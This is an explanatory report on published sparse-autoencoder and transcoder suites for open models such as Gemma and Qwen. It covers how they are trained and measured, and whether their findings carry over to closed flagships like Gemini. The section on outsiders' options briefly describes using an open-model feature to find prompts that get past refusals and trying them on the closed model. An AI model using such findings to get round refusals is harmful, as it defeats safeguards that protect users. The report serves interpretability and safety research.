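# Published Sparse Autoencoders and Transcoders for Open Models: Do Their Findings Transfer to Closed Flagships?

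## What is a feature dictionary, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A feature dictionary is a simple neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts that people can often name. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Google DeepMind has published large sets of dictionaries for its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. AI developers also train dictionaries on their closed commercial models but mostly keep those private, so outsiders who use dictionaries learn mainly about open models. How far findings from open models transfer to closed ones is unsettled, partly because "transfer" can mean several things.

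### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It processes the text in a stack of layers, of which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 26. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token.

A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running activation that all later layers read. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. Any one MLP or attention part typically supplies only a small fraction of the stream's contents.

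An activation holds information about many things at once. A neuron is one number in the list inside an MLP, and most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated concepts. Early interpretability researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for only one.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks. In one experiment, a network had to store five input features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in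 opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition is useful only if features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. For example, five features can be represented by directions of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, their sum points in the direction of the feature between them. The same procedure then detects that inactive feature and misses both active ones.

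An n-dimensional space holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition a "hypothesised cause" of neurons that are hard to read. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that something can read its value back despite the interference.

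### One feature from a dictionary

If concepts are overlapping directions and only a few are present on any token, then a tool could in principle recover the directions by looking for a few that add up to each activation. A sparse autoencoder does this. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and each $f_i$ is the strength of that direction on the current token. The number of directions, $M$, is much larger than the length of $x$, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Each learned unit, a direction together with its strength, is a feature.

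Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the first Gemma suite, shows a feature that responds to idioms. It fires on "hot" in a phrase about hot cakes, "Croesus" in a phrase about being rich, "socks" in a phrase about knocking someone's socks off, and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The words are unrelated except that each appears in an idiom. Training produced this direction without being set up to find idioms, and people saw the pattern afterward by looking at the text where it fired.

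The name of a feature is therefore a guess, often made by a language model. Researchers collect the examples on which a feature fires and ask a model for a label that describes what they have in common, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labeled one feature from layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B "references to dog behavior or training-related topics". Two features with the same label may fire on quite different text.

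The second gap is between the learned features and whatever the language model itself computes with. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to distinguish the two. Researchers hope that learning to rebuild activations from as few latents as possible will recover the concepts the model uses, but the training does not guarantee this.

Steering gives some evidence about whether a feature influences a model's output. In the procedure that Hussein and colleagues describe, the researcher encodes an activation into features, turns one up or down, decodes the result and puts it back into the model in place of the original activation. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a Gemma model asked about its preferences normally answers that it is a language model and has none. With a set of "pirate" features turned up, it answers that it loves plundering. Features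 that merely accompanied pirate talk would not have this effect.

### Gemma and Gemini

Google makes two families of language model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini under "Our most intelligent AI models" and Gemma under "Lightweight, state-of-the-art open models". Google's flagship, its strongest deployed model, is Gemini 4 Carbon, introduced on October 28, 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers reach it through Google's apps and a paid API. They send in text and get output back but can't access the weights or activations, so they can't train a feature dictionary on the model.

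Gemma models are open siblings of Gemini, built by Google with related technology and released with weights that anyone can download. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google designed Gemma 3 together with the Gemini family and gave it Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, so both models split text into the same pieces. Google also trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible next tokens. Gemma 3 trained on 256 sampled candidates per token.

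This tie is weaker than it may sound, because distillation rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers but not for reaching them in the same way. The architectures can also differ. Gemma 3 27B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, while Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only some of them. Outsiders also cannot judge the gap in size. The leaderboard reproduced in the Gemma 3 report leaves the parameter counts for the Gemini models blank.

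Open models with published dictionaries can also be older than the closed models they are used to study. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google has since released Gemma 4, which Google's *Gemma 4* describes as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. Gemma 4 is much stronger than Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, of 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Someone who applies findings from Gemma Scope 2 to Gemini 4 Carbon is generalizing to a different model family and across several model generations.

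It is easy to mistake a finding about an open model for one about a closed flagship. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) wrongly described the suite as a set of tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models". Google DeepMind's own announcement is more careful. It cites C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped to find a possible route to a cancer therapy, as an example of the behaviour such tools might explain, but notes that the dictionaries come from a different model.

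Anyone can look up the scam-email feature in Gemma 3 and see which words activate it, but nobody outside Google can look for a counterpart in Gemini. Can we learn anything about Gemini from the Gemma 3 feature?

### Four things "transfer" can mean

Suppose a researcher finds the idiom feature in a Gemma model and says that the finding transfers to Gemini. That could be any of four claims:

1. *Shared feature*: Gemini also has a feature for idioms.
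2. *Shared role*: Gemini's idiom feature has the same effect on its output.
3. *Shared circuit*: the idiom feature connects to the same other features, in the same chain of steps.
4. *Shared method*: the technique that found the feature in Gemma also works on Gemini.

To establish a shared feature, someone has to train dictionaries on both models, run the same text through both, and check that the two features fire on the same tokens with similar strength. A shared tokenizer makes this easier because the tokens line up one to one. Comparing the directions themselves does not work, even if the two models' activations have the same length. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a representation such as a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The same is true of the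 residual stream. Two models could therefore behave identically and still have idiom directions that look unrelated, so a comparison has to use either the features' behaviour on text or a learned map from one space to the other.

A failed search is hard to interpret. Gemini might lack the feature, the dictionary might have been too small to give it a separate unit, or the larger model might divide idioms among several narrower features. A successful search also needs to be compared with a chance baseline, since with millions of candidates on each side, some pairs will correlate by chance.

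Correlation isn't enough to show that two features play the same role. The idiom feature in one model might steer a translation away from the literal wording, while its match in the other fires on the same phrases but affects nothing downstream. To check, a researcher must turn the matched features up or down by comparable amounts in both models, measure the change in output, and compare it with the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction. For safety work, a shared role often matters more than a shared feature. A feature that reliably fires when a model writes a scam is enough for monitoring, but suppressing it can prevent the scam only if the feature is a cause.

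It is harder still to show that a circuit transfers. A circuit is a chain of features in which earlier ones activate later ones and finally the output. In Neuronpedia's example for Gemma 2 2B, the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the answer is "Austin". A model might reach that answer by activating a feature for Texas and then one for Austin, or it might associate Dallas with Austin directly. Two models could give the same answer by different routes even if both have features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. To show that they share the circuit, researchers need dictionaries at many layers of each model. These are usually transcoders, which approximate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. Researchers then trace which features contributed to which on the same prompt, and test those links by intervention, for example by suppressing the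 Texas feature and checking whether the Austin feature also stops activating. The layer numbers don't have to match, because a deeper model can take the same steps at different depths.

The claim of a shared method can be true even when the other three claims are false. Supporting it requires evidence that the technique, trained afresh on each model, works about equally well on both, judged by some task and against simpler alternatives. A method has already crossed between developers. McDougall and colleagues took the cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to the MLP outputs of many layers, from work at Anthropic and trained versions for Gemma 3, but only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B. The number of parameters in such a dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation if done naively. A method can therefore transfer in principle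 but require too many parameters and too much computation to use on the large models where it is most wanted.

### Outsiders can test only one direction

When a developer publishes a finding about its closed model, anyone with enough computing power can look for the same thing in an open one. For example, Neuronpedia lets the public run circuit tracing, which Anthropic pioneered, on Gemma 2 2B. But a researcher who finds something in Gemma cannot look for it in Gemini's activations unless they work at Google or Google gives them access. Lieberum and colleagues cited a version of this problem as a reason for publishing their suite, since earlier large dictionaries came from proprietary models, which made them harder for other researchers to build on.

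Success in the testable direction does not imply equal success in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sibling's dictionary has 1 million features, a flagship's has 10 million, and 900,000 of them pair off one to one. Then 90% of the sibling's features exist in the flagship, but only 9% of the flagship's exist in the sibling. An outsider who looked in the sibling for randomly chosen flagship features would find about one in eleven and might conclude that the sibling is a poor guide, even though nearly all findings from the sibling would hold in the flagship.

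The 90% measures how far to trust a discovery made in the open model, while the 9% measures how much of the closed model a study of the open one could reveal. The second figure matters a great deal to anyone worried about a dangerous feature that exists only in the flagship. It is also the only one outsiders can estimate, and they can do so only from the findings that developers choose to publish, which are probably not typical. Developers are likely to choose clear and striking features, and these may well be the ones that recur most readily in other models.

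Outsiders have two partial substitutes. The first is to test a behavioural prediction through the flagship's public interface. For example, if a feature in Gemma suggests that a certain kind of prompt will get past Gemma's refusals, they can try that prompt on Gemini. If it works, the two models share the weakness, though its internal cause may differ. The second is to use a large open model as a proxy for the closed one. Gemma Scope 2 covers open models from 270M to 27B parameters in one family, so anyone can check whether findings from the smallest model hold in the largest, and vice versa. These checks don't test whether findings carry over from the 27B model to the flagship.

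## How are sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained?

A comparison of features between two models is partly a comparison of two training recipes, because the recipe affects how many features a dictionary has, how often they fire and how finely they divide a concept. Gemma Scope 2 is a good running example because it includes most of the architectures now in use, and McDougall and colleagues published equations for most of its training.

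### Encoder, decoder and threshold

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into a list $f$ of $M$ feature strengths. The decoder turns those strengths into an approximation $\hat{x}$, which is the earlier weighted sum of directions in matrix form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has one row of $W_{enc}$ and one column of $W_{dec}$. The feature's score is the dot product of its row and the activation, plus a bias. The column is the feature's direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the row and column start out identical but can diverge during training, so the direction a feature responds to can differ from the direction it writes.

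The function $\sigma$ turns scores into strengths, most of which are zero. Gemma Scope 2 uses the JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$\sigma(z_i) = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Early sparse autoencoders used a simpler function, the ReLU, which sets only negative scores to zero. Their training also used an L1 penalty on the sum of all the strengths, and training can reduce that penalty by making every active feature weaker than it should be. The JumpReLU does not change strengths above the threshold, and its penalty counts active features regardless of their strength.

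### A worked example

This example uses an activation of three numbers, $x = (2,\ 1.5,\ 0.3)$, and a dictionary of five features. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the biases are zero, each feature's encoder row is the same as its direction, and every feature has a threshold of 0.5.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
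| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.66 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1.5, 0). It misses the 0.3 at the end, so the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Two features are active, so L0 on this token is 2.

With a threshold of 0.2, feature 3 would also fire and the reconstruction would be exact. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily training penalises one more active feature.

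### What training minimises

The basic JumpReLU loss adds the squared error to a penalty on the number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the example has a loss of 0.09 + 0.4 = 0.49 with two active features and 0 + 0.6 = 0.60 with three. Training would therefore keep feature 3 inactive, even though this leaves a reconstruction error of 0.09.

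Training the thresholds this way is difficult because training adjusts each parameter in small steps, guided by the slope of the loss, and the number of active features usually has no slope. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same. Feature 3, for example, stays inactive whether its threshold is 0.50 or 0.49. McDougall and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope based on the scores close to the threshold. A setting called the bandwidth determines how close they must be. Lieberum and colleagues found that a large bandwidth gives sparse but less accurate dictionaries, and that the thresholds fail to train at all with a very small one. Both Gemma suites use a bandwidth of 0.001.

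The basic loss also controls L0 only indirectly. A researcher who wants about 50 active features has to try several values of $\lambda$ and see what comes out. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the penalty with a quadratic one that aims at a target, $L_0^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{quad} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^*} \left( \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^* \right)^2$$

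The slope of this penalty with respect to L0 is $4\lambda(L_0/L_0^* - 1)$. It is zero at the target and negative below it, so training also pushes L0 up when too few features are active. McDougall and colleagues explain that the factor $2/L_0^*$ roughly matches the slope to that of the basic penalty, $\lambda$, when L0 is twice the target. However, the printed formula gives $4\lambda$ there, while a factor of $1/(2L_0^*)$ would give $\lambda$. This discrepancy matters to anyone trying to reproduce the recipe.

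A dictionary can hit its target L0 and still contain features that fire on a large share of tokens, as some did in the first Gemma Scope. Such features are harder to name. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on high-frequency features, using the fact that a feature's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch of tokens. They describe this penalty in words but give no formula. An aggressive version could eliminate every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

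### A fixed number of features instead of a threshold

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains dictionaries for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, using a different rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ at 50 or 100. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because the number of active features is fixed in advance.

On the toy activation, TopK with $k = 2$ selects the same features as the threshold did. On a weaker activation such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), no feature reaches 0.5, so none fires under JumpReLU, but features 1 and 2 still fire under TopK. Whether a feature fires under TopK depends on how many other features scored higher, not only on its own score as in JumpReLU. Features for a concept that both Gemma and Qwen represent could therefore fire on different tokens in the two suites simply because the rules differ.

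BatchTopK keeps the $k \times B$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more features than others, but the average is fixed at $k$ per token.

With TopK, a feature that never ranks among the top $k$ receives no training signal and stays useless. The Qwen Team added an auxiliary loss, weighted at 1/32, to train these "dead" features on the error that the active features leave. Almost all the finished dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features. The team also discarded extremely large activations, which were most common on the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

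### The size of one dictionary

Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints the architecture of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers per token. A residual-stream dictionary of width 262,144 (2 to the power of 18) therefore contains:

- 262,144 × 5,376 = 1,409,286,144 encoder weights
- the same number of decoder weights
- 262,144 encoder biases, 262,144 thresholds and 5,376 decoder biases

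That comes to about 2.82 billion parameters to describe one activation at one layer, a tenth as many as Gemma 3 27B has. At 32-bit precision, the file would take up 11.3 gigabytes. Dictionaries of this size for all 62 layers would have 175 billion parameters in total, more than six times as many as the language model.

The training data is also large, since each example is a whole activation rather than a token. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary in the first Gemma Scope suite on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Few academic groups could repeat this, even on a model whose weights they can download.

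### Splitting, absorption and Matryoshka training

Besides adding new concepts, widening a dictionary can replace a general feature with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, where a narrow dictionary has one feature for punctuation marks, a wider one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in the first Gemma Scope, where one feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They did not consider this much of a problem, since both features are easy to find and name.

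Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", where a different feature that responds to variants of that word fires instead. To find out where the first-letter information had gone, they removed the "short" feature and measured how well the model could still name the letter. The effect was much larger than for any other feature. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, showing that the "short" feature had absorbed the general one.

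The toy dictionary shows why training favours this. Suppose feature 1 stands for "starts with S", feature 2 stands for the word "short", and the activation (2, 1.5, 0.3) comes from the token "short". Firing both features gives the loss of 0.49 computed above. If the direction of feature 2 changes to (0.8, 0.6, 0), feature 2 alone produces (2, 1.5, 0) at a strength of 2.5. The error is still 0.09, but only one feature is active, so the loss falls to 0.29. An encoder row of (1, −1.2, 0) keeps feature 1 from firing on this token, because its score is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, below the threshold. On another S-word with activation (2, 0, 0), feature 1 still fires at full strength. Someone who looked only at the texts where feature 1 fires would label it "starts with S" and not notice that it misses "short".

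Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. They also found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. This seriously complicates comparisons between models. Two models could represent "starts with S" in the same way, but the match would look imperfect if their dictionaries contained features with different gaps.

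Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, is the remedy that McDougall and colleagues adopted. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$. At each size, the first $m$ features must rebuild the activation without help from the rest, and the loss adds up all the errors:

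$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - (W_{dec}^{1:m} f_{1:m} + b_{dec}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $W_{dec}^{1:m}$ and $f_{1:m}$ are the directions and strengths of the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the auxiliary loss against dead features.

In the toy case, suppose the smallest size contains only feature 1. If feature 1 fires at strength 2 on "short", the reconstruction error at that size is 1.5² + 0.3² = 2.34. If it doesn't fire, the error is 6.34. Absorption would still reduce the sparsity penalty by 0.2 but would now add 4 to the reconstruction error, so training keeps the general feature firing on "short".

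Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 features. They measured absorption as the share of tokens on which a simple classifier trained on the raw activations recognises the first letter, but the letter's own features don't fire and another feature carries the information. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK dictionary. Splitting also fell, from about three features per letter to one. However, the nested dictionary explained 70% of the activations' variance, down from 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

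Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions "a version of Matryoshka loss" without giving its nested sizes. In the trained dictionaries, features early in the order fire significantly more often than later ones, as expected if they are more general. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that Matryoshka training "does not fully resolve" the faults of sparse autoencoders, and McDougall and colleagues themselves list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

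### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes in the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts what the MLP will output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Neuronpedia, for example, hosts a transcoder with 262,144 features for the layer 7 MLP of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. One feature is labeled "numbers followed by units or context". The transcoder replaces the MLP's 21,504 neurons with about 12 times as many features, but only 10 to 20 of them are active on an average token.

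Researchers who trace circuits prefer transcoders because it is hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. When one sparse autoencoder is applied before an MLP and another after it, a feature in the first affects a feature in the second through many neurons. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, and its response depends on everything else in the activation, so an effect measured on one prompt may be different on the next.

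Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders make the connection much simpler. If feature $i$ in an early layer has direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder row $e_j$, then on a given token

$$\text{direct contribution of } i \text{ to } j = f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the dot product is 0.4 and feature $i$ fires at strength 3, feature $i$ adds 1.2 to the score of feature $j$. The strength varies with the prompt, but the 0.4 is the same for every prompt because it comes from the weights alone. This calculation covers only the direct path on a single token. Effects that pass from one token to another also depend on the attention pattern, which researchers usually hold fixed.

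The same idea lets researchers study a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Transcoder features seem at least as easy to name as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small research model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, which is about equal given the small samples.

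A transcoder does have trouble imitating the parts of an MLP that are close to linear. With only a few dozen features active, its output can vary in only a few dozen directions at a time, while the MLP's can vary in far more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a skip connection, a single matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

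$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The skip transcoder's matrix models the linear part of the MLP's computation, and its features account for the rest. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, replacing the MLP output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 1.10%. A plain transcoder raised it by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder raised loss by 1.60% and the skip transcoder by 0.53%. Google DeepMind calls the skip connections in Gemma Scope 2 "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit work. Their drawback is that whatever passes through the matrix does not appear as a named feature.

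*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a newer objection, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of what a transcoder reveals was already visible in individual MLP neurons, without a dictionary.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

Information often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and several MLPs may add to it. When this happens, separate dictionaries for each layer represent one concept as several near-duplicate features. Two architectures are designed to merge these duplicates into a single feature.

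A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, takes in the residual stream before every MLP in the model and predicts the output of every MLP. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is the sum of contributions from features at that layer and below:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{(k \to \ell)} f^{(k)}$$

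Like the CLT, a crosscoder spans several layers, but it models activations instead of MLP computations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A standard crosscoder reads activations from several layers together and reconstructs all of them. Gemma Scope 2 uses a "weakly causal" version on four layers of the residual stream. Each feature reads from one of the four layers and can write only to that layer or later ones, so it can't use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

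| Dictionary | Takes in | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one place in the model | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The residual stream before one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream before every MLP | Every MLP's output |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | The residual stream at four layers | The same four activations, each from features at that layer or earlier |

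Restricting each feature to one input layer may lose little. *fmxcoders*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested standard crosscoders, whose features can read from every layer, and found that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature on average.

McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs explain a prediction with fewer features and connections than single-layer transcoders do. The smaller diagram is not necessarily more faithful to the model, because a CLT feature at layer 5 can write directly to layer 20 even if the model itself gets there through a series of steps in between. Single-layer transcoders are still workable for circuit analysis, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them, with 163,840 features each.

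Single-layer transcoders also need far fewer decoder weights than CLTs. A single-layer transcoder has one block of decoder weights, from its features to its own MLP's output. A CLT has a block from each layer to itself and to every later layer, so the number of blocks grows quadratically, to $L(L+1)/2$ for $L$ layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its CLT has 351 blocks, while a set of single-layer transcoders has 26. A CLT for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B would have 1,953 blocks, and each would be larger because the residual stream has 5,376 dimensions instead of 1,152. With 16,384 features per layer, the CLT decoder would need about 6.6 billion weights for the 1B model and 172 billion for the 27B model.

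The computation need not grow as quickly, because nearly all features are inactive on any given token. McDougall and colleagues used code that fetches only the decoder weights of the active features, which keeps computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. But all the weights still have to be stored, and the team had to split them across many chips.

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialize multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. At first they copied the earliest features in the Matryoshka order from each layer, but this produced several copies of the same concept. Their improved method goes through the layers from first to last. Each time it selects a feature, it excludes the most similar features in later layers, as measured by the dot product between the early feature's direction and the later feature's encoder row. This leaves room for other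 concepts. Training then starts with a high target L0 and lowers it over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they examined, the directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training, so the single-layer features had been a good approximation.

### Dictionaries for instruction-tuned models

Further training turns a base model into a chatbot and changes its activations. In the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for an instruction-tuned model on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues had the corresponding Gemma model answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. These dictionaries therefore learn from the model's activations as it writes its own replies, which is when behaviour such as refusal appears.

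Each of these dictionaries starts as a copy of the base model's dictionary, which earlier work had found to fit tuned models fairly well, and is then trained further on the chat data. This is faster than training from scratch and makes the two dictionaries easy to compare, since feature 500 in the tuned model's dictionary descends from feature 500 in the base model's. But the shared starting point also weakens the comparison as evidence. If the two features still look alike after fine-tuning, that may be partly because training put little pressure on them to change. Agreement between independently trained dictionaries would be stronger evidence.

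A few dictionaries in the suite also go through end-to-end fine-tuning. Rebuilding an activation accurately is only a proxy for keeping what the model uses, so this step puts the reconstruction back into the model and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{finetune} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error, KL measures how far the probabilities have shifted, $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two, and $\alpha$ continually rescales KL to the same size as the MSE.

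### How good is a dictionary?

Researchers commonly report three measures alongside L0. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares the dictionary's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

If the average activation in the toy example were zero, the FVU for that single token would be 0.09 / 6.34, or about 0.014. Real dictionaries have much higher FVUs. With 40 active features, the two dictionaries in the Matryoshka experiment explained 70% and 72% of the variance, which correspond to FVUs of 0.30 and 0.28.

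FVU treats all errors alike, whether or not the model uses the missing information. Researchers therefore also measure delta loss, the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for residual stream, attention and MLP dictionaries, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues had seen the same pattern and suggested that it comes from the residual stream's role as a bottleneck.

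Automated interpretability scores measure whether people could understand the features. In McDougall and colleagues' version, a language model writes an explanation of a feature, then uses it to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled set. Features that fire less often tended to score higher. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on the scores.

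McDougall and colleagues state that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for a dictionary's quality. The recommended settings depend on the task. For most purposes other than circuit work, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the models, suggests a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60. For circuits, Google DeepMind says users may prefer a width of 16,000, because the analysis quickly becomes more demanding as the width grows.

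The measures can also fail to detect a known fault, feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries scored about the same on an automated interpretability test, although the BatchTopK dictionary's absorption rate was ten times as high. A high score therefore does not show that a feature fires everywhere its label applies.

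## Which dictionaries are public, and what is known about the private ones?

Nearly all public dictionaries are for open models, because using one requires access to the model's activations. Neuronpedia lets visitors search about 50 million features and other directions, and its models include Gemma, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss but not Claude, Gemini or GPT-4. Outsiders know about dictionaries for those closed models from the developers' publications.

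### The main public suites

Google DeepMind published suites for its own models, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Alibaba published Qwen-Scope for its own models in April 2026. Outside researchers made the other widely used sets. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam trained transcoders for five Qwen3 models and published them in *Qwen-3 Transcoders* under the username mwhanna.

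A fellowship program at Anthropic produced cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as well as Circuit Tracer, a library that works with them. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the library as one of several re-implementations of the method that Anthropic used on its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Suite | Largest model | Layers | Dictionaries | Features in each | Base or tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
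| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | SAEs; transcoders for 2B | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | Base, plus three layers of the tuned 9B |
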